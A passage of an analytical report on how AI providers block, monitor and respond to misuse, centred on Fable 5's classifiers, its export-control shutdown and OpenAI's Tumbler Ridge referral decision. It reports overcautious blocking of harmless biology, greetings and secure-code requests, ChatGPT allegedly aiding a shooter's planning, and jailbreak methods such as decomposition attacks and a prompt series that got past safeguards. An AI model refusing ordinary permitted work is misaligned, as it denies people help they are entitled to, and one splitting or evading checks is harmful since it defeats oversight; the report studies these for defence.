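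The rule also treats each request as a separate event, but a user who keeps getting blocked may leave. The provider then loses that person's later requests, and a harmful user who leaves may find a model with weaker safeguards. The technology writer Mike Loukides described a mild case in August 2026. Claude Sonnet blocked a harmless set of saved instructions as possible cybersecurity work, which protected nobody. The same instructions ran on the smaller Claude Haiku, and a very similar set ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

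Finally, the rule offers only two choices, although a model can often do the safe part of a task. Like a fallback, partial help reduces the burden on honest users while still withholding most of what an attacker wants.

### Why most alarms are false

The probability *p* that a flagged request is harmful depends on both the classifier's score and how rare harmful requests are, so the score is not the same as *p*.

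Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 950 harmful sessions and 49,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged sessions are harmful. The share is this low, even though the classifier is fairly accurate, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one.

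The provider can add a second check that examines only the flagged sessions. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, 855 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones remain. Nearly half the alarms are then true, and the provider blocks one harmless session in 10,000 instead of one in 200.

This looks like a clear improvement, but the second check also lets 95 more harmful sessions through. Whether that is worth it depends on *H*:

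| Safeguard | Harmful sessions let through | Harmless sessions blocked | Total cost if *H* = 100*B* | Total cost if *H* = 1,000*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000*B* | 1,000,000*B* |
| One check | 50 | 49,995 | about 55,000*B* | about 100,000*B* |
| Two checks | 145 | about 1,000 | about 15,500*B* | about 146,000*B* |

The second check is the better choice only if *H* is below about 516 times *B*. For fraud or spam, a provider would probably want both checks. For weapons that could kill thousands, it might accept 50 false alarms for every true one. In practice, the provider would have to guess every number in the table, because it can't count the harmful sessions it misses.

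### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic sets its threshold below the point where harm begins, blocking some requests that it knows are probably harmless so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. It calls these blocked harmless requests a safety margin, and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier underestimates. It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, since a user who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches tasks that were unlikely to do harm. But outsiders can't see where the margin ends, so if someone gets the model to do a blocked task, it looks like a failure of the safeguards whether the task was dangerous or merely close to something dangerous.

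Anthropic wanted a wide margin so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but it still couldn't separate harmless from harmful requests as precisely as it wanted. It therefore chose to catch more harmful requests even if that meant blocking more harmless ones, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in August that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by "weeks or months".

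Broad blocking compares well with delaying the release. If Anthropic had waited, a biologist would have kept using Opus 4.8 or another existing model for everything. With broad blocking, the biologist got Opus 4.8 for biology and Fable 5 for other work. Few people were worse off, apart from those whose tasks failed when the model changed partway through.

The argument is less convincing against a third option, launching on the same day with a narrower margin and a little more risk. Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to wait. Goldman notes that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch. This doesn't make its reasoning wrong, but the company was weighing other people's inconvenience against both its own schedule and the risk of misuse.

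### What users ran into

Complaints began almost at once. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, said that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Others reported that it had refused a plain greeting (Claburn, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, 2026). The day after launch, a journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. Within a day or so the same question got a normal answer, so Anthropic was probably already adjusting the system.

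Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist before leaving, summed up the model's behavior as "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can’t help you."

These are anecdotes, and people whose requests went through had no reason to post about it. A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a better idea of the pattern. The tester took the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, and put them to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43:

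| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tester deliberately chose several subjects close to the forbidden ones. The test report also emphasizes that more questions were blocked in school biology than in virology, but with 15 questions each, a difference of four could be chance. The gap between the biology, chemistry and medicine questions (43 of 60 blocked) and the rest (none of 60) is much too large to be chance. It also matches what Anthropic had announced, so the safeguard was crude by design rather than malfunctioning.

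The zero for computer security is more surprising, given security researchers' complaints. According to AIChief, Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, said that asking for secure code was enough to cause a downgrade, and he suspected that the filter mostly looked for keywords. But exam questions about computer security are full of such keywords, and none of the 15 triggered the filter. The classifier may have reacted more to practical work, such as writing or reviewing code, than to vocabulary. That would fit its training, which Anthropic weighted towards long agent tasks, and would explain why professionals noticed the problem more than students did.

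During this test, blocked requests in Claude Code returned an error and no answer from Opus 4.8. A person can rephrase a blocked question, but when one agent has delegated part of a job to another, a single error can stop the whole job.

### How often the safeguards triggered

Published figures for the launch period range from 0.03% to more than 95%, mostly because they measure different things.

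Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and restated this as more than 95% of sessions involving no fallback. Silicon Canals combined the two statements and misquoted Anthropic as saying that the safeguards trigger in "more than 95% of sessions".

Anthropic's 0.03% estimate covered only the safeguard on building frontier language models, which was initially hidden. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* puts fallbacks in general at 0.05% of queries, a figure that doesn't appear in the launch announcement. It may have come from Cunningham and colleagues, who reported the same block rate for a system covering only weapons. Tech Jack Solutions cites a rate of 2% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but that came from benchmark runs, where the mix of tasks differs from that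 in customers' sessions.

The 5% figure is therefore the best available, but it depends heavily on the word "sessions". As the blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out, a session in a chat window may be a single question, while an agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls over several hours. If each step has a small independent chance *q* of triggering a classifier, the chance that a session of *n* steps triggers it at least once is

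1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 0.05%, a one-step session triggers it 0.05% of the time, a 100-step session 4.9%, and a 500-step session 22%. Real steps aren't independent, since a job about tax returns may never come near a forbidden subject and a job about viruses may do so constantly. But an average over all sessions probably understates how often long agent jobs got interrupted, and Anthropic recommends the model for those jobs.

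The 5% also includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, though these must be a small minority if harmful sessions are even roughly as rare as in the illustration above. Flagging 5% of the 10 million sessions would raise 500,000 alarms. Even if those included all 1,000 harmful sessions, the provider would catch only 50 more of them than with the single check, while blocking about 449,000 more harmless sessions. That is worthwhile only if *H* is at least about 9,000 times *B*. A fallback that preserves 80% of the value for honest users lowers this ratio to roughly 1,800, or a little more if the weaker model also gives attackers some help.

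For biological weapons, a ratio of thousands of false alarms to each misuse stopped seems quite plausible, since one success could be a catastrophe and a false alarm usually means a somewhat worse answer to a homework question. That ratio is harder to defend for finding software flaws, because the typical harm is smaller and the blocked user is often protecting their own system.

### The government's order

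On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials about Fable 5. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold, according to media reports gathered by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. By Friday evening the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

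The order covered people outside the United States and non-citizens working inside it, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect the shutoff, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time. According to Nolan, the US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

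The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both parties had found the jailbreak, officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Other officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic said the government had offered only "verbal evidence" and no specific concerns, and a person familiar with the company said it got 90 minutes' notice. Both accounts could be partly true, because officials may have pressed hard for a fix without providing technical evidence.

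The government could reasonably fear that more bypasses would follow the first. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. They also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, although the basis for this suspicion is unclear and Anthropic said that nobody in the White House had raised it. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable. Only two months earlier, Anthropic itself had considered models of this class too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also said that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before launch.

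But the argument concerns how easily someone could bypass the safeguards, and leaves out what they would gain. Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks. It found that Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic names could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Anthropic called the work routine defence that Fable 5 blocked only because of the safety margin.

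If this is right, the bypass added almost no harm, and under the blocking rule there is no reason to prevent it, let alone to shut down the whole model. But the finding comes from the company with the most to gain from it, and it covers only the flaws in the report. The same technique might still unlock something worse on a harder target. Some independent evidence supports the broader point that Fable 5's abilities were less exclusive than officials believed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a Prague company reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable security results with a much smaller model and a better harness. This suggests that the gap between Fable 5 and its rivals was partly due to engineering that others can copy.

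Another dispute over what counts as a bypass arose that week. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers came from other models and the rest contained only public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

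Critics thought the order was far out of proportion. Dean Ball called it "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Politicians in France and Britain saw the order mainly as a warning about depending on American technology. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

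### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions "extraordinarily strong".

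The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is odd because Anthropic had just argued that the behaviour it now blocked was harmless and available elsewhere. If preventing misuse is the only consideration, the change protected almost nobody and made the product worse for honest users.

Blocking more harmless use makes more sense if the provider considers the harm another shutdown would do. The earlier shutdown lasted two and a half weeks, during which the false-positive rate was effectively 100% for every user. Users might well prefer a few more interruptions to the risk of that happening again. But a provider trying to avoid a shutdown also has reason to block whatever might alarm an official, even if it wouldn't help an attacker, and the users it blocks have no say.

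In July Anthropic released Opus 5 with narrower blocks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that its classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. On one benchmark, the share of tasks that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%. As part of this change, Opus 5 may now look for flaws in the source code that programmers write, but not in the compiled programs that users receive.

The line between source code and compiled programs is a sensible proxy for who is asking. People who maintain a program nearly always have its source code, while someone attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. The proxy works less well for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and the line blocks defenders who need to check a product they bought. Still, it gives the classifier some evidence of the user's likely purpose, which widening or narrowing the margin can't do.

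Mowshowitz argues that accepting 99% protection instead of 100% is a great trade if it removes this many false alarms, and wonders why Anthropic did not give Fable 5 the same improvement. Mowshowitz suspects that trouble with the White House prevented it, but offers no direct evidence. Whether 99% is enough also depends on how much harm the remaining 1% could do. That 1% is easier to accept for Opus 5, which is worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks.

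On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for blocking, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, without necessarily doing so. Anthropic says it did the latter, and that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't give before-and-after miss rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one.

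Anthropic still blocks much professional biology because legitimate work can resemble dangerous work, not because its filter is badly tuned. Scientists developing captopril, a blood-pressure drug, began by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A classifier that blocked everything resembling work on toxins and pathogens would block these projects too.

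Mowshowitz doubts that the remaining restrictions achieve much, because blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, which did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology tests. Anthropic answers that Opus 5 is weaker at long research projects, partly because it wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges how much a task requires. Mowshowitz replies that a capable user could correct both faults. If so, Opus 5 would help an attacker nearly as much as Mythos 5, and blocking would prevent little. If Anthropic is right, the restriction still gives some protection against well-resourced groups, which Anthropic says are the ones it worries about.

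Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the model's adjusted safeguards as part of an effort to address customers' concerns. Data Science Dojo reports that false positives fell by 60% for cybersecurity and 85% for biology, though the biology figure may be the August change reported again.

### Who pays for the caution

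Security researchers' main objection is that broad blocking hinders defenders more than attackers. A blocked attacker can try a stolen account, another company's model or a long series of rephrased requests, but a defender who follows the rules has fewer options. Anthropic made a version of this argument against the government in its statement of 12 June, which Willison reproduced, pointing out that defenders use the capability in question every day. Suiche's example is especially awkward for the company because a programmer who asks for secure code is trying to make attacks harder.

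Fallback only partly answers this objection. At launch, defenders whose requests were blocked got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and they could apply for looser restrictions on Opus 4.8. Holding everyone back for a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems if attackers also have only weaker models, but it just slows the repairs if attackers have something as good as Fable 5. Suiche thought the caution was understandable so early on and expected the safeguards to improve.

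The classifiers still block some harmless use. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers models up to Fable 5.2, people doing routine cybersecurity work should still "expect high fallback rates", and Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so an agent can trigger a block by reading material its user never saw. After a fallback in the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the block again.

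Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, even when the user receives no output from Fable. The charge applies to requests blocked for biology, building frontier language models or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Anthropic says this discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Charging does make it more expensive to test the classifier thousands of times, but honest users in those fields can also be charged for requests that were blocked by mistake.

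Learners have the least protection against having harmless requests blocked by mistake. A professional can often prove who they work for and what they are authorised to do, but a teenager revising for a biology exam or a hobbyist learning to find bugs usually can't. Until August, the teenager would have found most biology questions blocked. Opus could answer nearly all of those questions just as well, so the loss in any one session was small. The loss is greater for someone whose experiments with an agent keep ending in warnings about cyberattacks or bioweapons, and who concludes that the subject is off limits.

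## Watching accounts over time and responding to misuse

A provider can reasonably block less if it has a good chance of noticing harm later by monitoring what each user does over days or months. Monitoring doesn't interrupt anyone, so a learner who asks one strange question among many ordinary ones can keep working. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the provider has to keep records of what people did and sometimes have an employee read them. Monitoring may also catch irreversible harm too late, so it can't replace the classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

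### What a single request leaves out

The espionage group of 2025 got Claude's help partly by dividing each intrusion into small technical jobs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this kind of decomposition attack from "direct harm", in which a single message achieves a harmful purpose by itself. In a decomposition attack, the user or another agent spreads the purpose over many requests, which may go to different tools and agents so that none has enough context to recognise the plan.

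Harm that comes from repetition, such as mass reporting or the dating-app fraud, is just as hard to see in a single request.

A longer record helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one project in 10,000 is malicious, and a certain kind of step is twice as common in malicious projects as in honest ones. Seeing one such step raises the chance of malice from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is too low to act on. If a user takes ten such steps and each is independent evidence, the odds grow by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and the chance of malice reaches about 9%, which is high enough to justify a closer look.

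By the same arithmetic, monitoring can't reliably tell a penetration tester with a signed contract from an intruder. Each step is about equally common in both kinds of project, so even a long record barely changes the odds that the project is malicious. The provider then needs evidence from outside the session, such as who owns the target.

Simple counting can catch crude repetition from one account. It is less effective when somebody divides the work among fifty accounts, so the provider also has to identify which accounts belong together.

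### From stored sessions to a decision

Providers can't read millions of sessions by hand, so they use language models to summarize them. Anthropic described an early system, Clio, in December 2024. A model labeled each conversation with its topic and other features. Software then grouped similar conversations, and a model named each group while leaving out personal details. Analysts saw the groups instead of the chats. In one case, the groups revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

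In February 2025 Anthropic described a related method for monitoring agents that operate a computer. A model summarised each interaction, then combined the summaries into an overview of what the customer was doing. A reviewer could read the overview and decide whether to look at the details. Anthropic's example of a harm visible only in the overview was a click farm, which fakes popularity by repeatedly clicking on things.

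OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the later stages. Automated systems look for signs of a violation in what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known harmful material. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a small number of cases that might involve serious real-world harm.

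The time people need to read flagged sessions limits how quickly they can respond to misuse. In the earlier illustration of 10 million sessions, one check flagged about 51,000. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take roughly 8,500 hours. A second automated check reduced the number to about 1,850, which would take about 310 hours. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. When reviewers fall behind, no one may act on a flag for some time.

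Staff also have to decide what to look for. When some ChatGPT users began losing touch with reality, OpenAI did not see how widespread the problem was. The Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. Grouping conversations, as Clio did, partly avoids this problem because nobody has to define the harm in advance, but someone still has to recognise that a group is harmful.

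A good investigator can also follow a case beyond the provider's own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli think tank, a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the whole cluster of accounts, though the campaign seems to have reached few people. Most of the evidence of deception was on the public web, so a classifier checking a single request for a social media post would never have found it.

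### Research on detecting harm across a sequence

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) measured how often attacks succeed when they split a harmful task into separate requests. On the paper's collection of questions, image requests and agent tasks, these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The paper also tested a small model that judged each new request together with the ones before it. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor had a defence success rate of 93%, though it was cheaper than the reasoning models used for comparison. It remained effective when unrelated requests were mixed in.

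Rereading the whole record at every step takes a lot of compute in a long agent session. If a session has 500 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the monitor processes about 125 million tokens, 250 times the length of the session. Reusing earlier computation reduces the compute needed, but a monitor that retained what it had read would avoid most of the problem.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes such a monitor, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues built at the AI company Reflection AI. It is a small recurrent classifier that reads the working model's activations and updates a compact memory at every token. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of agent sessions from automated attacks and outside vendors. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3 detected 72.7% by reading the text. Running the monitor on one additional graphics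 processor slowed the working model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

Alfano and colleagues set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. That rate would be far too high for automatic bans, but it could be acceptable for a first stage that passes flagged sessions to a second check. The detection rate is measured per chunk and the false-alarm rate per session, so the two figures don't directly show how many malicious sessions the monitor would catch. The share could be higher than 93.1%, because the monitor has several chances to flag a session with several harmful chunks. But the test attacks came from automated systems and vendors, and a patient human attacker might be harder to detect.

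A monitor can sometimes catch misuse without understanding the whole plan. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that when a harmful task is split across requests, the agent typically does some lesser harm, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the one that completes the plan. The benchmark gives credit for a flag on any of the requests, including ones the agent refuses. This is reasonable if the aim is to bring the case to a person's attention, but a high score doesn't prove that the monitor can infer a hidden purpose from harmless steps.

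Repeated attempts after a refusal are another clue, and *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists them among the signs of misuse. But honest people also rephrase a request when a filter blocks it by mistake. While Fable 5 was blocking school biology questions, a student trying a third wording would have looked a little like someone testing the filter for gaps. A wide safety margin blocks more honest requests, which annoys users and makes repeated attempts weaker evidence of misuse.

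Misuse is harder to detect when its pieces are in separate sessions. *Magnet* (2026) tracks the capability a user accumulates across sessions. This helps because a user who got one component in May and another in June may now be able to do something that a reviewer wouldn't suspect from either session alone. The provider can only connect the two if it still has some record of the May session.

### Scoring an account

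When several accounts look suspicious, investigators have to choose which to investigate first. Anthropic gave each of the 832 banned accounts a risk score that adds together scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. The score draws on the account's activity in the chat apps, Claude Code and the API, as well as classifier results and outside intelligence.

Security teams often multiply such factors instead, because an attack usually needs all of them to succeed. Guru and colleagues object that multiplying discards cases they want to see. Their main example is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread between machines. The product would be zero because the user means no harm. Yet the model has given someone a dangerous tool, and the company needs to know that its safeguards allowed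 this.

The table shows the difference with invented scores from 0 to 10 for each part:

| Account | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with an accidental exploit | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Malware author with no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Small-time phisher | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the phisher first and gives the other two a score of zero, while adding them ranks the phisher last. Much of the trouble with multiplying comes from treating "no evidence" as zero. If the lowest score were 1, the products would be 56, 72 and 27, the same order as the sums. But an investigator rarely knows that somebody's intent is exactly zero, and a sum is less sensitive to such guesses than a product.

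Adding can give an innocent person a high score. A professional with permission to write exploits would look much like the novice. Guru and colleagues say that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score therefore makes sense for deciding whose activity to examine and which safeguard to fix. Using it alone to decide whom to ban would punish the novice for what the agent did. Results from banned accounts also cannot show how often the score would rank an honest user above a criminal.

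### Warnings, bans and shared intelligence

The mildest response is a warning. On 9 December 2026 OpenAI announced warnings inside ChatGPT and temporary account pauses to help prevent violence. A warning may make an impulsive person stop, and it does little damage if it is sent by mistake. Someone running a fraud will probably just learn that the provider has noticed, so warnings seem better suited to people in a crisis or close to breaking the rules than to organised criminals.

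A ban stops further help from that account. OpenAI says it may also close the person's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Bans work best when opening another account is difficult and the harmful project still needs the model. A ban did little about the surveillance platform in Mali, which was already finished. Bans are also awkward when an attacker uses a stolen API key, because the provider has to cut off the key and warn its owner, who is one of the victims.

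A banned user can move to another company. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so one provider might see only the translation work while another sees the malware. Companies therefore share what they learn, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya.

Technical clues lose value quickly, though. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. A shared list of the malware's digital fingerprints would soon be out of date. The operator's methods, such as taking over hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, are probably harder to change and more useful for other defenders to know about.

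### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

Reporting a user to the police is the most serious response. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, according to DW. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The case involved conversations with a chatbot, but a company that runs agents must also decide whether to tell the police when monitoring suggests a user may be about to hurt someone.

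In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers considered both whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning". The Decoder gives the standard as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Not everyone at the company agreed with the outcome. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the system flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated whether to contact the police.

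In this case the monitoring worked up to the point where OpenAI had to decide what to do. The software found the account, people read it and OpenAI banned it. But the ban left the company knowing less about what the person was doing, and OpenAI had told nobody outside the company. The shooter also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police had released the shooter's name.

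The standard was hard to meet, because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot whom they will attack or when. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer a case without knowing the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts would also help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

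The date of that change matters because if the new standard was in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had banned for violence under the old one. O'Leary's letter says the company began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests at least part of the work came before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. Rechecking old cases seems an obvious step whenever a provider loosens its criteria, though it is possible only if the records still exist.

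The letter followed a meeting at which ministers threatened legislation if the company did not improve quickly, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

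In September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Court filings in December quoted some of the chats. McQue reports the allegation that the company did not act on internal warnings (*How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, 2026). An amended lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate shooting scenarios (CBS News, *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*).

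These claims come from people suing the company. If the magazine request was in the account that OpenAI reviewed in June 2025, it is hard to see how reviewers found no credible planning. If it came later, on the second account, OpenAI's worse failure was not recognising a banned user.

A looser standard would also lead to more wrongful police visits. Suppose one in 500 people whose chats look this alarming would go on to attack someone. Referring all 500 would send the police to 499 others for every attacker. That may be worthwhile when the alternative is a school shooting, but a wrongful police visit does far more harm than a blocked request, and some of those 499 people would be writing fiction or describing thoughts they had no intention of acting on.

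Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many concerned a specific person. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these numbers.

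OpenAI supported its statement that referrals were disrupting violent plots by linking to a report about a farmer in Brazil. The police accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested in June, so his case was apparently not among the 200 referrals of the third quarter.

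His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Anyone judging a referral needs the whole conversation, because the replies could count for or against the user. They could show whether he proposed a plan himself or answered "yes" to the chatbot's suggestion.

OpenAI reports child exploitation on a much larger scale. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. US law requires those reports, and the material is usually easier to define than a risk of violence. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting and applied it in private. Owen and Hayes, at McGill University, argue that Canada should bring chatbots under its planned online harms law.

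### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

Monitoring and outside researchers also turn up ways around the safeguards, and a provider needs to know which to repair first. The dispute over Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was partly about this, because officials and Anthropic had no common way of saying how serious it was. When the model returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four properties:

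- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores are added together unless capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak goes into level 0, however broad or easy it is. The account score doesn't let one zero erase everything else, but a zero is more reasonable here, because repeating a jailbreak doesn't help someone who gains nothing from it beyond what freely available tools offer.

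Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the result would have been serious. The same finding today would have a capability gain of zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. By this standard, Amazon's bypass would also be at level 0 if Anthropic is right that other models could produce everything in the report.

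The score therefore depends heavily on what counts as an available tool. If two companies sell equally powerful models and each excuses its own jailbreaks by pointing to the other's product, both could score zero while attackers use either one. The fair comparison is with what the other model will do with its safeguards on. Anthropic's wording, about tools and information an attacker can already access, allows this reading, but an agreed standard would have to make it explicit.

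The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow technique reveals a serious flaw in widely used software, or if a fix is unlikely soon. This rule limits how far a company can play down its own failures, although the company may still score capability gain itself.

Anthropic has also invited security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to collect reports of security flaws, often paying a "bug bounty" for them. A confidential report can reduce a jailbreak's severity, since a technique that a trusted researcher keeps private scores zero for discoverability. Reporting also gives people who like testing limits something useful to do with what they find.

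Bounty programmes can also attract criminals. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. The attacker also seems to have gathered other people's bounty reports to learn about targets. A good bounty report is therefore only weak evidence that the person who sent it is honest.

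### What monitoring costs honest users

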